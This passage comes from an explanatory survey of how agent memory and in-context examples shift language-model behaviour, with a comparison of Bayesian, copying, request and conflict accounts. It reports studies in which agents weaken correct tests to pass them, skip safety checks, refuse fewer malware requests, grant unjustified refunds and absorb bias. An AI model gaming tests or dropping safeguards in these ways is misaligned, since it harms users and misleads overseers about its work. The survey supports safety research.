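5. The software stores the new task and actions too, so they can become demonstrations later.

The software often compares two tasks by turning each into a list of numbers and measuring the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The three agents retrieved one to four records at a time.

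Some agents keep the full record of a task, which works as a demonstration. Others condense it into a rule or strategy, which is closer to an instruction. Memory can also hold conversations with users or text the agent has read, which may not contain a worked example. The studies below cover all of these kinds of memory. They use benchmark tasks or simulated users, so their rates are not estimates for agents in commercial use.

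### A memory full of refunds

Suppose the shop replaces its customer-service assistant with an agent that learns from experience. In the first month, 200 customers ask for a refund. Half of them are owed one because they received broken goods, and the agent decides every case correctly. Of the customers who get a refund, 90% give the top rating, compared with 10% of those it refuses. The software stores only the top-rated cases.

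In the second month, a customer wants to return a coat she has already worn. The software retrieves the four highest-rated cases that resemble hers. In all four, the goods were broken and the agent gave a refund, but the records also fit a rule that anyone who asks gets one. If the agent refunds the coat, the happy customer gives the agent the top rating, and the software stores the mistaken refund as a successful case. The table shows what happens if the agent now refunds half of the customers who are owed nothing.

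| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds granted | 100 | 150 |
| Refunds refused | 100 | 50 |
| Refunds stored | 90 | 135 |
| Mistaken refunds stored | 0 | 45 |
| Refusals stored | 10 | 5 |

Every decision stored in the first month was right, so a check for wrong decisions would find nothing. The problem began with the choice of which cases to store. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of misleading memories, similarly reports that agents giving advice may underestimate the risk of a behaviour when their memories contain only its successful outcomes.

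Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested 40 cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt contained a memory of past actions and the feedback they had received, followed by a new request. Seven models gave no unsafe responses without the memory, but with it an average of 71.8% of their responses were unsafe. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the memories by hand to bring out the failure, so an ordinary memory might have a much weaker effect.

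Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs, they found that the agent had recently refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. They conclude that it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This is plausible, but deleting that record and repeating the test would be a better check than reading the logs.

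### Errors that spread through retrieval

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for what an agent should store. They ran their three agents, mostly on GPT-4o-mini, through between 1,200 and about 2,400 tasks each. The table shows each agent's success rate.

| What the software stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
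| Work that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Work that matches the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference for network attacks was only about three tasks. The strictest rule worked best for all three agents. It represents a careful human checker, but the researchers simulated the checker with an answer key, which a working agent would not have.

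The more closely a task retrieved from memory resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, and they saw it with both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They show it in charts of running averages rather than as a single number. The pattern alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks tend to have similar right answers, so an agent that ignored its memory would also give similar outputs.

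A second test avoids this problem. For the driving agent, the researchers kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's own stored actions with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so errors in the stored actions must have been causing some of the failures. Under the two looser storage rules, the gap between the agent's own records and the corrected ones widened during the run, as one would expect if mistakes were producing more mistakes. Under the strictest rule, the gap gradually closed.

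### Fewer refusals after harmless work

Memory can also change which requests an agent accepts. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 ordinary programming problems in three rounds and distil strategies from its attempts. When they then asked it to write malicious software, the agent refused 99.4% of requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them.

The share of requests that produced a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of requests produced neither a refusal nor a successful attack, probably because the agent wrote incomplete or irrelevant code. Refusals therefore fell by more than working malware increased.

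The strategies also lengthened the prompt, and the added length alone could have weakened the model's refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents gathered short summaries of experience from harmless tasks only, then received harmful requests to carry out on websites. As a control, the researchers replaced the retrieved experience with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows how often the agents carried out the harmful requests.

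| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length explains little of the increase. The rates are all whole numbers, which suggests that the test used about 100 requests, so Claude's increase may come from only five of them. But experience raised the rate in all five models, and on a separate test GPT-4o became less safe as the software retrieved more records at a time.

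Zhao and colleagues also read cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved records that showed how to perform actions, such as opening and placing objects, but not when to stop. In some cases, the agent had only learned the right output format from the experience, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed. Such cases made up at most 17% of the total on websites and 18% to 39% in a simulated household. Part of the decline in safety therefore came from greater competence rather than greater willingness to do harm.

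The result seems to conflict with Dai and Patel's finding that harmless examples made Llama and Gemma refuse more. But their harmless examples were mostly general conversations and were mixed with harmful ones, whereas the agents' memories contained only procedures for completing harmless tasks. Procedures might encourage a model to act, while conversations might bring out its usual assistant persona. The difference could also come from the models, since the two experiments used different ones. Giving the same model both kinds of examples would help separate these explanations.

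### Rules that agents write for themselves

When an agent summarises its work, the summary can apply to more situations than the work did. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, distinguish this error from a mistake in reading a record. Let *H* be what happened, and let sc(*H*) be the set of situations in which its lesson is warranted. If a note *m* claims to cover the set sc(*m*), it is too broad when:

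sc(*m*) \ sc(*H*) ≠ ∅

The note covers at least one situation that the history does not justify. A full transcript is the history itself, so it has the same scope. If an agent applies a transcript too widely, the error must occur when the agent reads it.

To compare notes with transcripts, the researchers gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, a simulated user told it to stop asking. In later sessions, the agents faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing payment details, where a simple check would have revealed a problem.

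Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With transcripts of the chores, they skipped it in 10% to 60% of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task. With their own notes, Sonnet skipped it 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 35% to 58%. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said, but a note's breadth did not reliably predict how often the agent acted unsafely, so reading the notes is not enough to find the dangerous ones.

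The user's request to stop asking is an instruction, so these transcripts do not test imitation alone. Another experiment comes closer to doing so. In it, an agent repeatedly worked on correct, locked code that failed an outdated test. The right fix was to update the test, but nobody told the agent to do this. After ten such sessions, the agent had a note based on its own good work.

The researchers then reversed the situation, so that the test was right and the locked code was wrong. In one case, the code kept certain records for 0 days instead of the required 3,650. Agents with notes weakened the correct tests, which hid faults like this one. On a benchmark where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5's.

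An agent can relearn a faulty rule after the rule is deleted if records of the actions it led to remain. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent might follow a bad rule, store a record of the resulting actions and later derive the same rule from that record. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, but these do not prove that one rule caused the next, since a difficult type of task could lead an agent to the same bad rule twice.

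### Biased stories, debates and books

Memory can change an agent's judgments even when it contains no worked examples of those judgments. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, had a simulated user ask an agent ordinary test questions over 100 turns. Up to 30% of the questions came with a biased story, such as one that blamed a personal setback on some group. The agent answered each question, and software stored the exchange. The memory therefore contained biased remarks from the user but no examples of the agent making a biased decision.

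After every 20 turns, the researchers asked the agent to score people who differed only in a trait such as race, age or religion. They measured inequality as follows:

GBV = √[(1/*K*) Σ (*s*ₖ − *s̄*)²]

Here *K* is the number of groups, *s*ₖ is the average score of group *k*, and *s̄* is the average over the groups. GBV stands for generalized bias variance, although the square root makes it a standard deviation. GBV is about 8.2 if three groups average 60, 50 and 40, and zero if all the groups have the same average.

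When the rate of biased stories was highest, GBV had risen by turn 80 by 1.7 to 5.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 0.2 to 2.4 points for Claude Haiku 3, depending on the memory system. The researchers repeated the same test throughout, so the increase cannot come from a change in the questions. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes that risk in long-running tests, where a change in the stream of tasks can increase unsafe behaviour even in agents without memory.

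Of the six models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the small Llama 3.2 3B changed little. Ma and colleagues suggest that the Llama model changed little because it learns less from its context, which fits the earlier finding that small models tend to ignore flipped labels.

Bias also spread from one subject to another. When all the stories concerned one kind of bias, inequality also rose for the other kinds in 70% of comparisons. Random changes would produce increases about half the time, so the spread is less general than 70% might suggest. Stories about age often reduced other biases, perhaps because they focused the model on efficiency.

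Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied whether models changed position after debate, persuasion, reading or web research, none of which supplies demonstrations. They asked models the same questions before and after each activity, and also gave them tasks in which the choice of action implied a position, such as booking a vegan restaurant. The table shows how often two of the models changed position.

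| Activity | GPT-5, stated view | GPT-5, action | Claude Sonnet 4, stated view | Claude Sonnet 4, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The first two activities concerned safety and moral dilemmas, while the last two concerned politics, so the difference between the two pairs may partly reflect the subject. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had asked the same questions twice with no activity in between. Such changes seem rare in GPT-5's stated political views, given its 1.7% figure after research, but they may be more common with moral dilemmas.

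A model that reads a good argument should sometimes change its position. The risk for an agent is that the change carries over to later tasks without the user knowing. Unlike in the refund example, the agent here has no past decision to copy, so searching its memory for bad decisions would find nothing.

### Filtering, deleting and warning

Besides comparing storage rules, Xiong and colleagues tested a second remedy, deleting records later. They tried removing records that the software rarely retrieved, records that had led to poor results when retrieved, or both. The table shows success rates and the number of records left when results were judged with the answer key.

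| Records deleted | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Rarely used | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both kinds | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting records that led to poor results when reused helped all three agents, even though the storage rule had already kept out most wrong answers. A correct piece of work can therefore be a bad example for other tasks, just as the shop's justified refunds were a bad example for handling the customer with the worn coat.

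This method needs a reliable judge. When a language model judged the results instead of the answer key, deleting records with poor results lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. The shop's judge would have to check decisions against the refund policy rather than use customer ratings, which skewed the memory. The shop would also have to store correct refusals that customers disliked.

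Adding a warning to the prompt takes almost no effort but achieves less. Shao and colleagues told their agents that the memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 28% of the earlier drop. In the 40 cases with hand-written histories, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Liu's system message, which labelled bad advice as untrusted, worked far better in Gemini, but that label may not suit an agent's memory, which the agent is meant to rely on.

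A fixed instruction to be fair also did little against the biased stories. Ma and colleagues had more success with a second model that inspected memories and attached a label describing any bias it found. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the inspector, the growth in bias fell by 43% to 55%. With Llama 3.2 3B, the effect was inconsistent, and bias grew faster than with no remedy in three of the six combinations of model and memory system. This method therefore needs a capable second model, which adds to the cost of running the agent.

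Records of refusals can restore some of an agent's caution. Zhao and colleagues report that agents became safer when their memories included refusals of harmful tasks, but the agents also began to refuse harmless ones.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the full records but writing a new rule for each task and discarding it afterwards. They compared this with storing the rules for reuse, using household tasks in a text-based simulation and simulated online shopping. Discarding the rules raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate on the household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7%. Qwen3-Coder-Next was already good at these tasks and improved only from 92.7% to 96.0%. Both models also did better at shopping.

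Across three models and three benchmarks, this design used fewer model calls on average than the designs that stored records, rules or both, even though it wrote new rules. This was partly because the agent could skip the rule and use the records directly. The tests measured success at ordinary tasks, not safety, and the stored records can still pass on old mistakes.

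## What the cases share, and four accounts of how models read examples

Researchers have studied unintended lessons with different models, questions and scoring methods, so the counts of examples in this table are only roughly comparable.

| What the prompt showed | Examples needed | How far the behaviour spread | Larger models | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues that happened to match the labels | 4 for a planted word, about 8 for text length | To new items with the same cue | Mixed results | Instructions, examples that break the coincidence |
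| False answers and faulty code | 1 wrong answer among several right ones, or 3 buggy solutions | Mostly within the task shown | Larger Codex models had a wider gap | Switching off a few attention heads, telling agents to be careful |
| Insults and answers to harmful requests | About 8 for insults, about 200 for harmful requests | To new topics if the examples were varied | Needed fewer examples | A warning around the prompt, fine-tuning |
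| Harmless and harmful compliance together | 4 were enough for the mix to matter in three models | To new harmful requests | Nobody varied size alone | Harmless examples in two models, putting the harmful ones first |
| Flattery and agreement | 1 earlier reply, with a weak effect | No clear evidence beyond similar questions | Nobody varied size alone | A user who accepted correction |
| Bad advice and false trivia | 2 to 16 | To unrelated questions | No clear trend | True answers mixed in, a message marking the advice as untrusted |
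| Harmless facts about a notorious person | 3 to 10 | To the model's stated identity and views | No clear trend | For a fine-tuned persona, assistant answers in the matching format |
| Stereotypes and unequal labels | 8 to 50 for income predictions | To new people in the same task | No clear trend | Searching for fairer examples, a direct statement about gender |
| An agent's own past work | 1 to 4 records at a time | To similar tasks, and to some harmful requests | Similar rises in a small and a large Qwen3 | Deleting records that had led to poor results |

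The cases differ most in how far the behaviour spread. A planted word affected only the reviews that contained it, while eight pieces of reckless advice changed what Gemini told someone who felt lonely.

Researchers have proposed four accounts of how a model reads examples: it infers a hidden concept from them, copies their surface patterns, infers what the user is asking for, or gives the context priority over its safety training. These accounts overlap, so the most useful findings are those that only some of them can explain.

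### A hidden concept behind the examples

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) started from the documents a model reads in training. A short biography, for example, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. The researchers call this unstated property a latent concept.

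Suppose a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". A model that has inferred the concept of a biography will continue with "Polish". Because it can't be certain of the concept, its prediction is an average over all of them:

*p*(output | prompt) = Σ *p*(output | concept, prompt) × *p*(concept | prompt)

The prompt is unlike a real biography, which would move from "German" to an occupation, not to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can succeed anyway. After *n* examples, the weight of a rival concept relative to the right one is multiplied by *e*^(*nr*), where *r* is the average log of the ratio between an example's probability under the rival and its probability under the right concept. If each example is half as probable under the rival, ten examples divide the rival's relative weight by 1,024.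 The proof requires each example to give more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples hide.

The inputs, as well as the labels, carry some of this information. This could explain why random labels did so little harm in the experiments by Min and colleagues. A list of film reviews with random labels still suggests that the task is to judge film reviews.

Xie and colleagues also trained small models on artificial text with known concepts. The models learned from examples, and learned better when the examples were longer or there were more of them. The order of the examples also affected how well the models did, and in some settings they did better with no examples. But the proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that the right concept was among those in the data, and real text has no agreed list of concepts.

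*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that a model might select the most probable concept instead of averaging over all of them. If a persona's probability rises from 45% to 55%, a model that averages changes its answers gradually, while one that selects switches completely to that persona. If models select, one more example could suddenly change their behaviour.

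### The belief model

Bigelow and colleagues turned this idea into a formula for how many examples it takes to bring out a persona. They consider only two hypotheses, the persona *c* and its complement *c*′, which covers everything else. The prior odds are how strongly the model favours *c* over *c*′ before it reads any examples, and the posterior odds are how strongly it does so afterwards. For a set of examples *x*, Bayes' rule gives:

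*p*(*c* | *x*)/*p*(*c*′ | *x*) = [*p*(*c*)/*p*(*c*′)] × [*p*(*x* | *c*)/*p*(*x* | *c*′)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log[*p*(*x* | *c*)/*p*(*x* | *c*′)]

The last term is the evidence from the examples. The researchers assume that a concept's log-probability falls by a fixed amount for each answer that contradicts it. In their prompts, all *N* answers fit the persona and contradict its complement, so the evidence should grow in proportion to *N*.

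Models learn more slowly than that in long prompts. The researchers therefore borrow the power law from earlier work on many-shot prompts and assume that the *n*th example contributes *An*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Replacing the sum of these contributions with an integral gives:

∫₀ᴺ *An*^(−α) d*n* = *AN*^(1−α)/(1 − α) = γ*N*^(1−α)

Here γ stands for *A*/(1 − α). Writing *b* for the log prior odds gives the belief model:

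log posterior odds = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, converts log odds *z* into a probability:

σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The behaviour flips when the log odds reach zero and the probability reaches 50%. Solving for *N* gives the number of examples needed:

*N*\* = (−*b*/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. The evidence then equals the square root of *N*, and the behaviour flips at (4/1)², or 16 examples.

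| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the persona's answer | Probability if the log odds are 2 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 4 | −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 36 | 2 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 64 | 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% |

The first four examples add as much to the log odds as the next 12, but they raise the probability by only 10 percentage points, while the next 12 raise it by 38. The change looks sudden because the sigmoid is steepest near 50%, even though each new example adds less evidence than the one before. If training had lowered *b* to −8, reaching 50% would take 64 examples instead of 16.

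### Why steering acts like a change of prior

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. To make a vector for psychopathy, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the activations for questions with the psychopathic answer and subtracted the average for the same questions with the opposite answer.

They assume that the model represents a persona as a direction among its activations. If *v* measures how far the current activations extend in that direction, the log odds of the persona are *av* plus a constant. Adding the steering vector *m* times raises *v* by *m* and the log odds by *am*, whatever the prompt contains. In the belief model, the prior odds are the part that doesn't depend on the examples, so steering has the same effect as changing them:

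log posterior odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

In the table's last column, steering adds 2 to the log odds, and the flip comes after 4 examples instead of 16. Steering by the same amount in the other direction would delay the flip to 36 examples. This equivalence in the formula doesn't show that steering alters a separate store of expectations inside the model.

### Tests on personas and flipped labels

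The main test used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, on psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 examples. For each prompt length and steering strength, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random selections of examples, giving 725 averages per dataset and model. They then fitted the four parameters *a*, *b*, γ and α.

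To check the formula, the researchers repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values. The predictions had an average correlation with the models' behaviour of 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and 0.97 in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Predictions of the flip point had correlations of 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

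The formula also worked in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which began to match the personas after a few examples. The formula did less well, with a correlation of 0.87, on traits the models already favoured, such as an interest in science. On financial news with systematically swapped sentiment labels, the correlation was 0.96, although Llama needed many more examples to follow the swap than to adopt a persona.

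The researchers held out some steering strengths when fitting the formula but used every prompt length, so these correlations don't show that it can predict a model's behaviour in long prompts from short ones. A developer who wanted to know whether 1,000 examples would flip the behaviour of a model tested with 50 would need a test that held out the longer prompts. Very strong steering also broke the pattern, pushing the probabilities towards 50% even in long prompts.

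### Whether a good fit shows a belief

The belief model's testable claim is that the log odds of a behaviour equal a constant plus a steering term plus a power of *N*. The sigmoid alone would fit any yes-or-no behaviour, because any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as the sigmoid of some log odds. The model has four adjustable parameters and many of the averages are close to 100%, so other S-shaped formulas might achieve a similar correlation.

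In the belief model, each new example adds less evidence than the last. This is also an empirical adjustment that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, since an ideal reasoner would count the hundredth example as much as the first if the examples were independent and equally informative. The model doesn't reproduce the power law it draws on, either. For long prompts, it predicts that the negative log-probability of the persona's answer shrinks roughly like *e*^(−γ*N*^(1−α)), which eventually falls faster than any power law.

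Arora and colleagues built a different Bayesian formula, in which the expected probability of the next example is:

[(*P*₊)^(*Kn*+1) ρ₊ + (*P*₋)^(*Kn*+1) ρ₋] / [(*P*₊)^(*Kn*) ρ₊ + (*P*₋)^(*Kn*) ρ₋]

Here *n* is the number of examples, ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the demonstrated behaviour and the alternative, *P*₊ and *P*₋ are the probabilities of an example under each, and *K* measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. Each example raises the log odds by the same amount, *K* log(*P*₊/*P*₋). Two Bayesian formulas can both fit data from language models well but imply different weights for the hundredth example. Curves with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well.

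The small models that Arora and colleagues trained on artificial text give a better reason to take the priors seriously. Five sources made up equal shares of that text, and the priors the researchers recovered from the fits were noisy but roughly equal. If the formula merely traced the curve, there would be no reason to expect this match. The same check isn't possible for Llama or Gemini because nobody knows their training mixtures.

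Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability a model assigns to the persona's answer as its belief in the persona. But a model that had learned only how to answer one kind of questionnaire would assign the same probability, even with balanced "Yes" and "No" answers. The case for a shared hidden state would be much stronger if *b* and γ, fitted to questions about psychopathy, also predicted how often the model gave callous advice in its own words.

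The fit also doesn't show whether a model averages over concepts or selects one. An average over 100 prompts would rise smoothly even if each prompt made the model switch completely, but at a different point. The researchers acknowledge that their formula describes averages better than individual prompts, and that their main tests cover only two-way choices.

### Evidence from inside the network

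One answer to the objection is to look for the supposed belief in a model's activations. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, first did this in small models for which they could calculate the right belief exactly. In one experiment, each training sequence recorded the rolls of one of three biased dice. After a few rolls, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each die produced them.

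The researchers defined a task vector for each die as the average activations after many of its rolls, minus the average over all dice. After removing the overall average and the contribution of the latest roll, they found that the activations were close to a weighted mixture of the three vectors:

activations ≈ β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃

Here the θs are the task vectors, and the βs are positive weights that add up to 1. The βs closely matched the exact probabilities of the dice. When the researchers replaced the βs with other weights, the model's predictions moved towards those of the new mixture.

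Yan and colleagues then gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the correct persona in one early layer rose from a third to 0.95. This resembles the curve the belief model predicts, but it is weaker evidence than the dice results. The researchers had no exact posterior to compare with the weights, and they did not alter the weights to see whether Llama's answers changed. The three weights also had to add up to 1, and the default assistant was not an option, so the initial third is little evidence of what Llama really expected. The activations may also partly reflect the subject of the statements rather than who seems to be speaking.

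The small models could also learn tasks outside their training set, mostly by using a separate set of directions. In the dice experiment, removing those directions eliminated 96% of the benefit of context for new dice but only 4% for familiar ones. Removing the task vectors mainly harmed predictions for familiar dice. Recognising a known concept and learning a new pattern can therefore be separate processes within one model, and the belief model mainly describes recognition. Swapped sentiment labels may require more new learning, which could be why Llama took longer to follow them.

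The task-vector account failed when the models had to match brackets over long distances, because no short summary of the text was enough to predict the next bracket. Some prompts may likewise have no single "belief" that captures what the model has learned from them.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied how one inferred concept relates to others. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate each one after every sentence on six emotions, including happiness and fear. Linear probes predicted these ratings from activations recorded when Llama had read the story without a question about emotions. The typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

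The researchers then measured how close the emotions were to one another in Llama's ratings and in its activations. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.92, although six emotions give only 15 pairs. Steering Llama towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering towards one emotion generally affected nearby emotions more than distant ones.

A similar arrangement of dispositions could explain why examples of recklessness with money lead to recklessness with people's health. If the two lie close together, evidence for one would also raise the probability of the other. But the experiment tested how a model reads stories, and ratings of a sad story don't show that Llama would write or behave sadly. A more direct test would map the distances between kinds of bad conduct and check whether they predict how far the effects of examples spread.

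### Copying, requests and conflict

In copying, the model finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and repeats what came after it, as the false induction heads in GPT-J did with wrong labels. This requires no inference about who is speaking or why. If models read examples this way, an example should matter most for questions that resemble it, and the model should not produce behavior that appears nowhere in the prompt. Switching off the heads that carry earlier answers forward should also remove much of the effect.

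Alternatively, the examples might act as an implied instruction, such as a request for another wrong answer or for a performance in character. On this request account, the same examples should have a large effect when the prompt seems to invite imitation and little effect when it doesn't. A model should also drop the behaviour when the person with the authority to ask for it makes clear they want a real answer.

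If Afonin and colleagues are right that safety conflicts with following the context, a model should show signs of recognising the danger just before it gives a dangerous answer, and instructing it to favour either side should change how often it gives such answers. The conflict account does not apply to a shortcut such as the word "Tuesday", because the examples have no safety training to overcome.

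Unlike the copying and conflict accounts, the hidden-concept account predicts that individually harmless examples can together lead a model to infer a harmful character. The model should then show traits that usually accompany that character in its training data, even if no example contains them.

### Findings that separate the accounts

The facts about Hitler fit this prediction because they changed the model's answers to unrelated questions, even though they contained no political opinions to copy and no harmful answers to counteract its safety training. The request account can also explain the result if the model takes the facts as an invitation to role-play, as Berczi thinks it largely does.

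Harmless and harmful compliance had unequal effects, which rules out the simplest copying account, in which a model repeats whatever the assistant did before. A more refined account, in which examples have more influence when they resemble the request, could explain the difference, because harmful examples are more like a harmful request. But no copying account easily explains why a mostly harmless mixture made Llama comply less than it did with no examples, since none of the examples contained a refusal to copy.

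Dai and Patel ask whether the examples all count towards one general belief about compliance or towards a narrower belief about harmful requests. The answer depends on which hypotheses a model compares. If the hypotheses are an ordinary assistant and one that answers everything, both are equally likely to give a helpful reply about cooking, so the reply doesn't change the odds, as in OLMo. If the alternative to the ordinary assistant is a malicious one that sometimes gives bad answers, the same reply favours the ordinary one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary assistant gives such replies 95% of the time and the malicious one 90%. Each harmless example then multiplies the odds of malice by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, which is the dilution seen in Llama and Gemma.

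A choice between a cooperative assistant and an uncooperative one would produce amplification instead. The hidden-concept account can therefore fit all of these results, but only because a researcher can choose the hypotheses after seeing the results. Testing the account would require getting the hypotheses from another source, such as the model's activations.

The effect of example order is harder to explain. Multiplying probabilities gives the same product in any order, and the belief model depends only on the number of examples, so moving the harmful ones should have no effect. But moving them changed compliance in three of the four models. Copying is consistent with this result if the model's attention favours recent text. An inference account can also fit it, with the added assumption that the concept may change partway through a prompt, as the subject of a conversation does. Recent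 examples would then be better evidence of the current concept.

The belief model also doesn't fit one case. When γ is positive, it predicts that more examples make the behaviour more likely, but in a test with a single set of examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer misaligned answers as the amount of risky financial advice grew. Copying doesn't predict this decline either. The conflict account could explain it if the danger became more obvious as the examples accumulated, and the request account could if the model began to treat the prompt as a possible trick.

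Changes in framing best support the request account. Gemini imitated bad advice presented as demonstrations but ignored the same advice presented as documents, which is hard to explain as copying. The result for advice presented as an assistant's earlier replies is more informative. The model seldom gave misaligned answers unless the prompt told it to continue in the same manner, even though its apparent past conduct should be excellent evidence if it were inferring its own character. The conflict account is compatible with this result, since the instruction would increase the context's influence.

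But an explicit request is not always necessary. Dai and Patel also presented their examples as earlier turns in a conversation, with no instruction to continue, and Gemma's compliance still rose sharply. Claude 2.0 answered harmless questions with insults, although the users had no obvious wish to be insulted. The request account can explain these cases only if the examples themselves imply the wish, which makes it much harder to distinguish from inference about a persona.

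Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile, but putting insecure code in its prompt did not, which is a problem for a strong version of the persona account. The copying account predicts that the prompt wouldn't make the model hostile, because a question about philosophy doesn't resemble a programming task. The hidden-concept account can also explain the prompt result if careless but harmless programmers write most insecure code, since the code would then be poor evidence of malice. It would still have to explain why fine-tuning on the code made the model hostile.

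The reasoning traces that mentioned danger do not show that the conflict account is right, because a model that thinks the user wants bad advice, or one that is playing a malicious character, can also recognise the harm.

More than one process can also affect the same answer. When Llama copied the demonstrated opening but refused the request, copying could be the right explanation for the first few words but a poor one for the rest.

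### Accounts at different levels

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from describing a model at different levels. Bigelow and colleagues cite the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. The belief model describes how answers change with the number of examples. Attention heads that copy earlier answers could help produce this change, so evidence for them need not be evidence against the belief model.

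The same formula can describe inference about a request. The hidden quantity is then what the author wants rather than who is speaking, and the examples are evidence of it. Safety training could be represented as low prior odds, which would explain why harmful answers need more examples than insults do. The accounts still compete where they predict different behaviour, as they do for an assistant's past replies with and without an instruction to continue them.

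The belief model makes these connections testable. If copying heads supply its evidence, switching them off should reduce γ and leave *b* unchanged. If safety training only makes bad conduct less likely at the start, it should lower *b* without changing γ, which is roughly what Arora and colleagues found in Llama 3.1.

OLMo fits this division less neatly. The influence of harmless examples disappeared after preference optimization. Lower prior odds alone would not produce this effect, because it is a change in what an example counts as evidence for. Dai and Patel leave open whether the model came to represent cooperation and harmful compliance separately or only began to answer as if it did.
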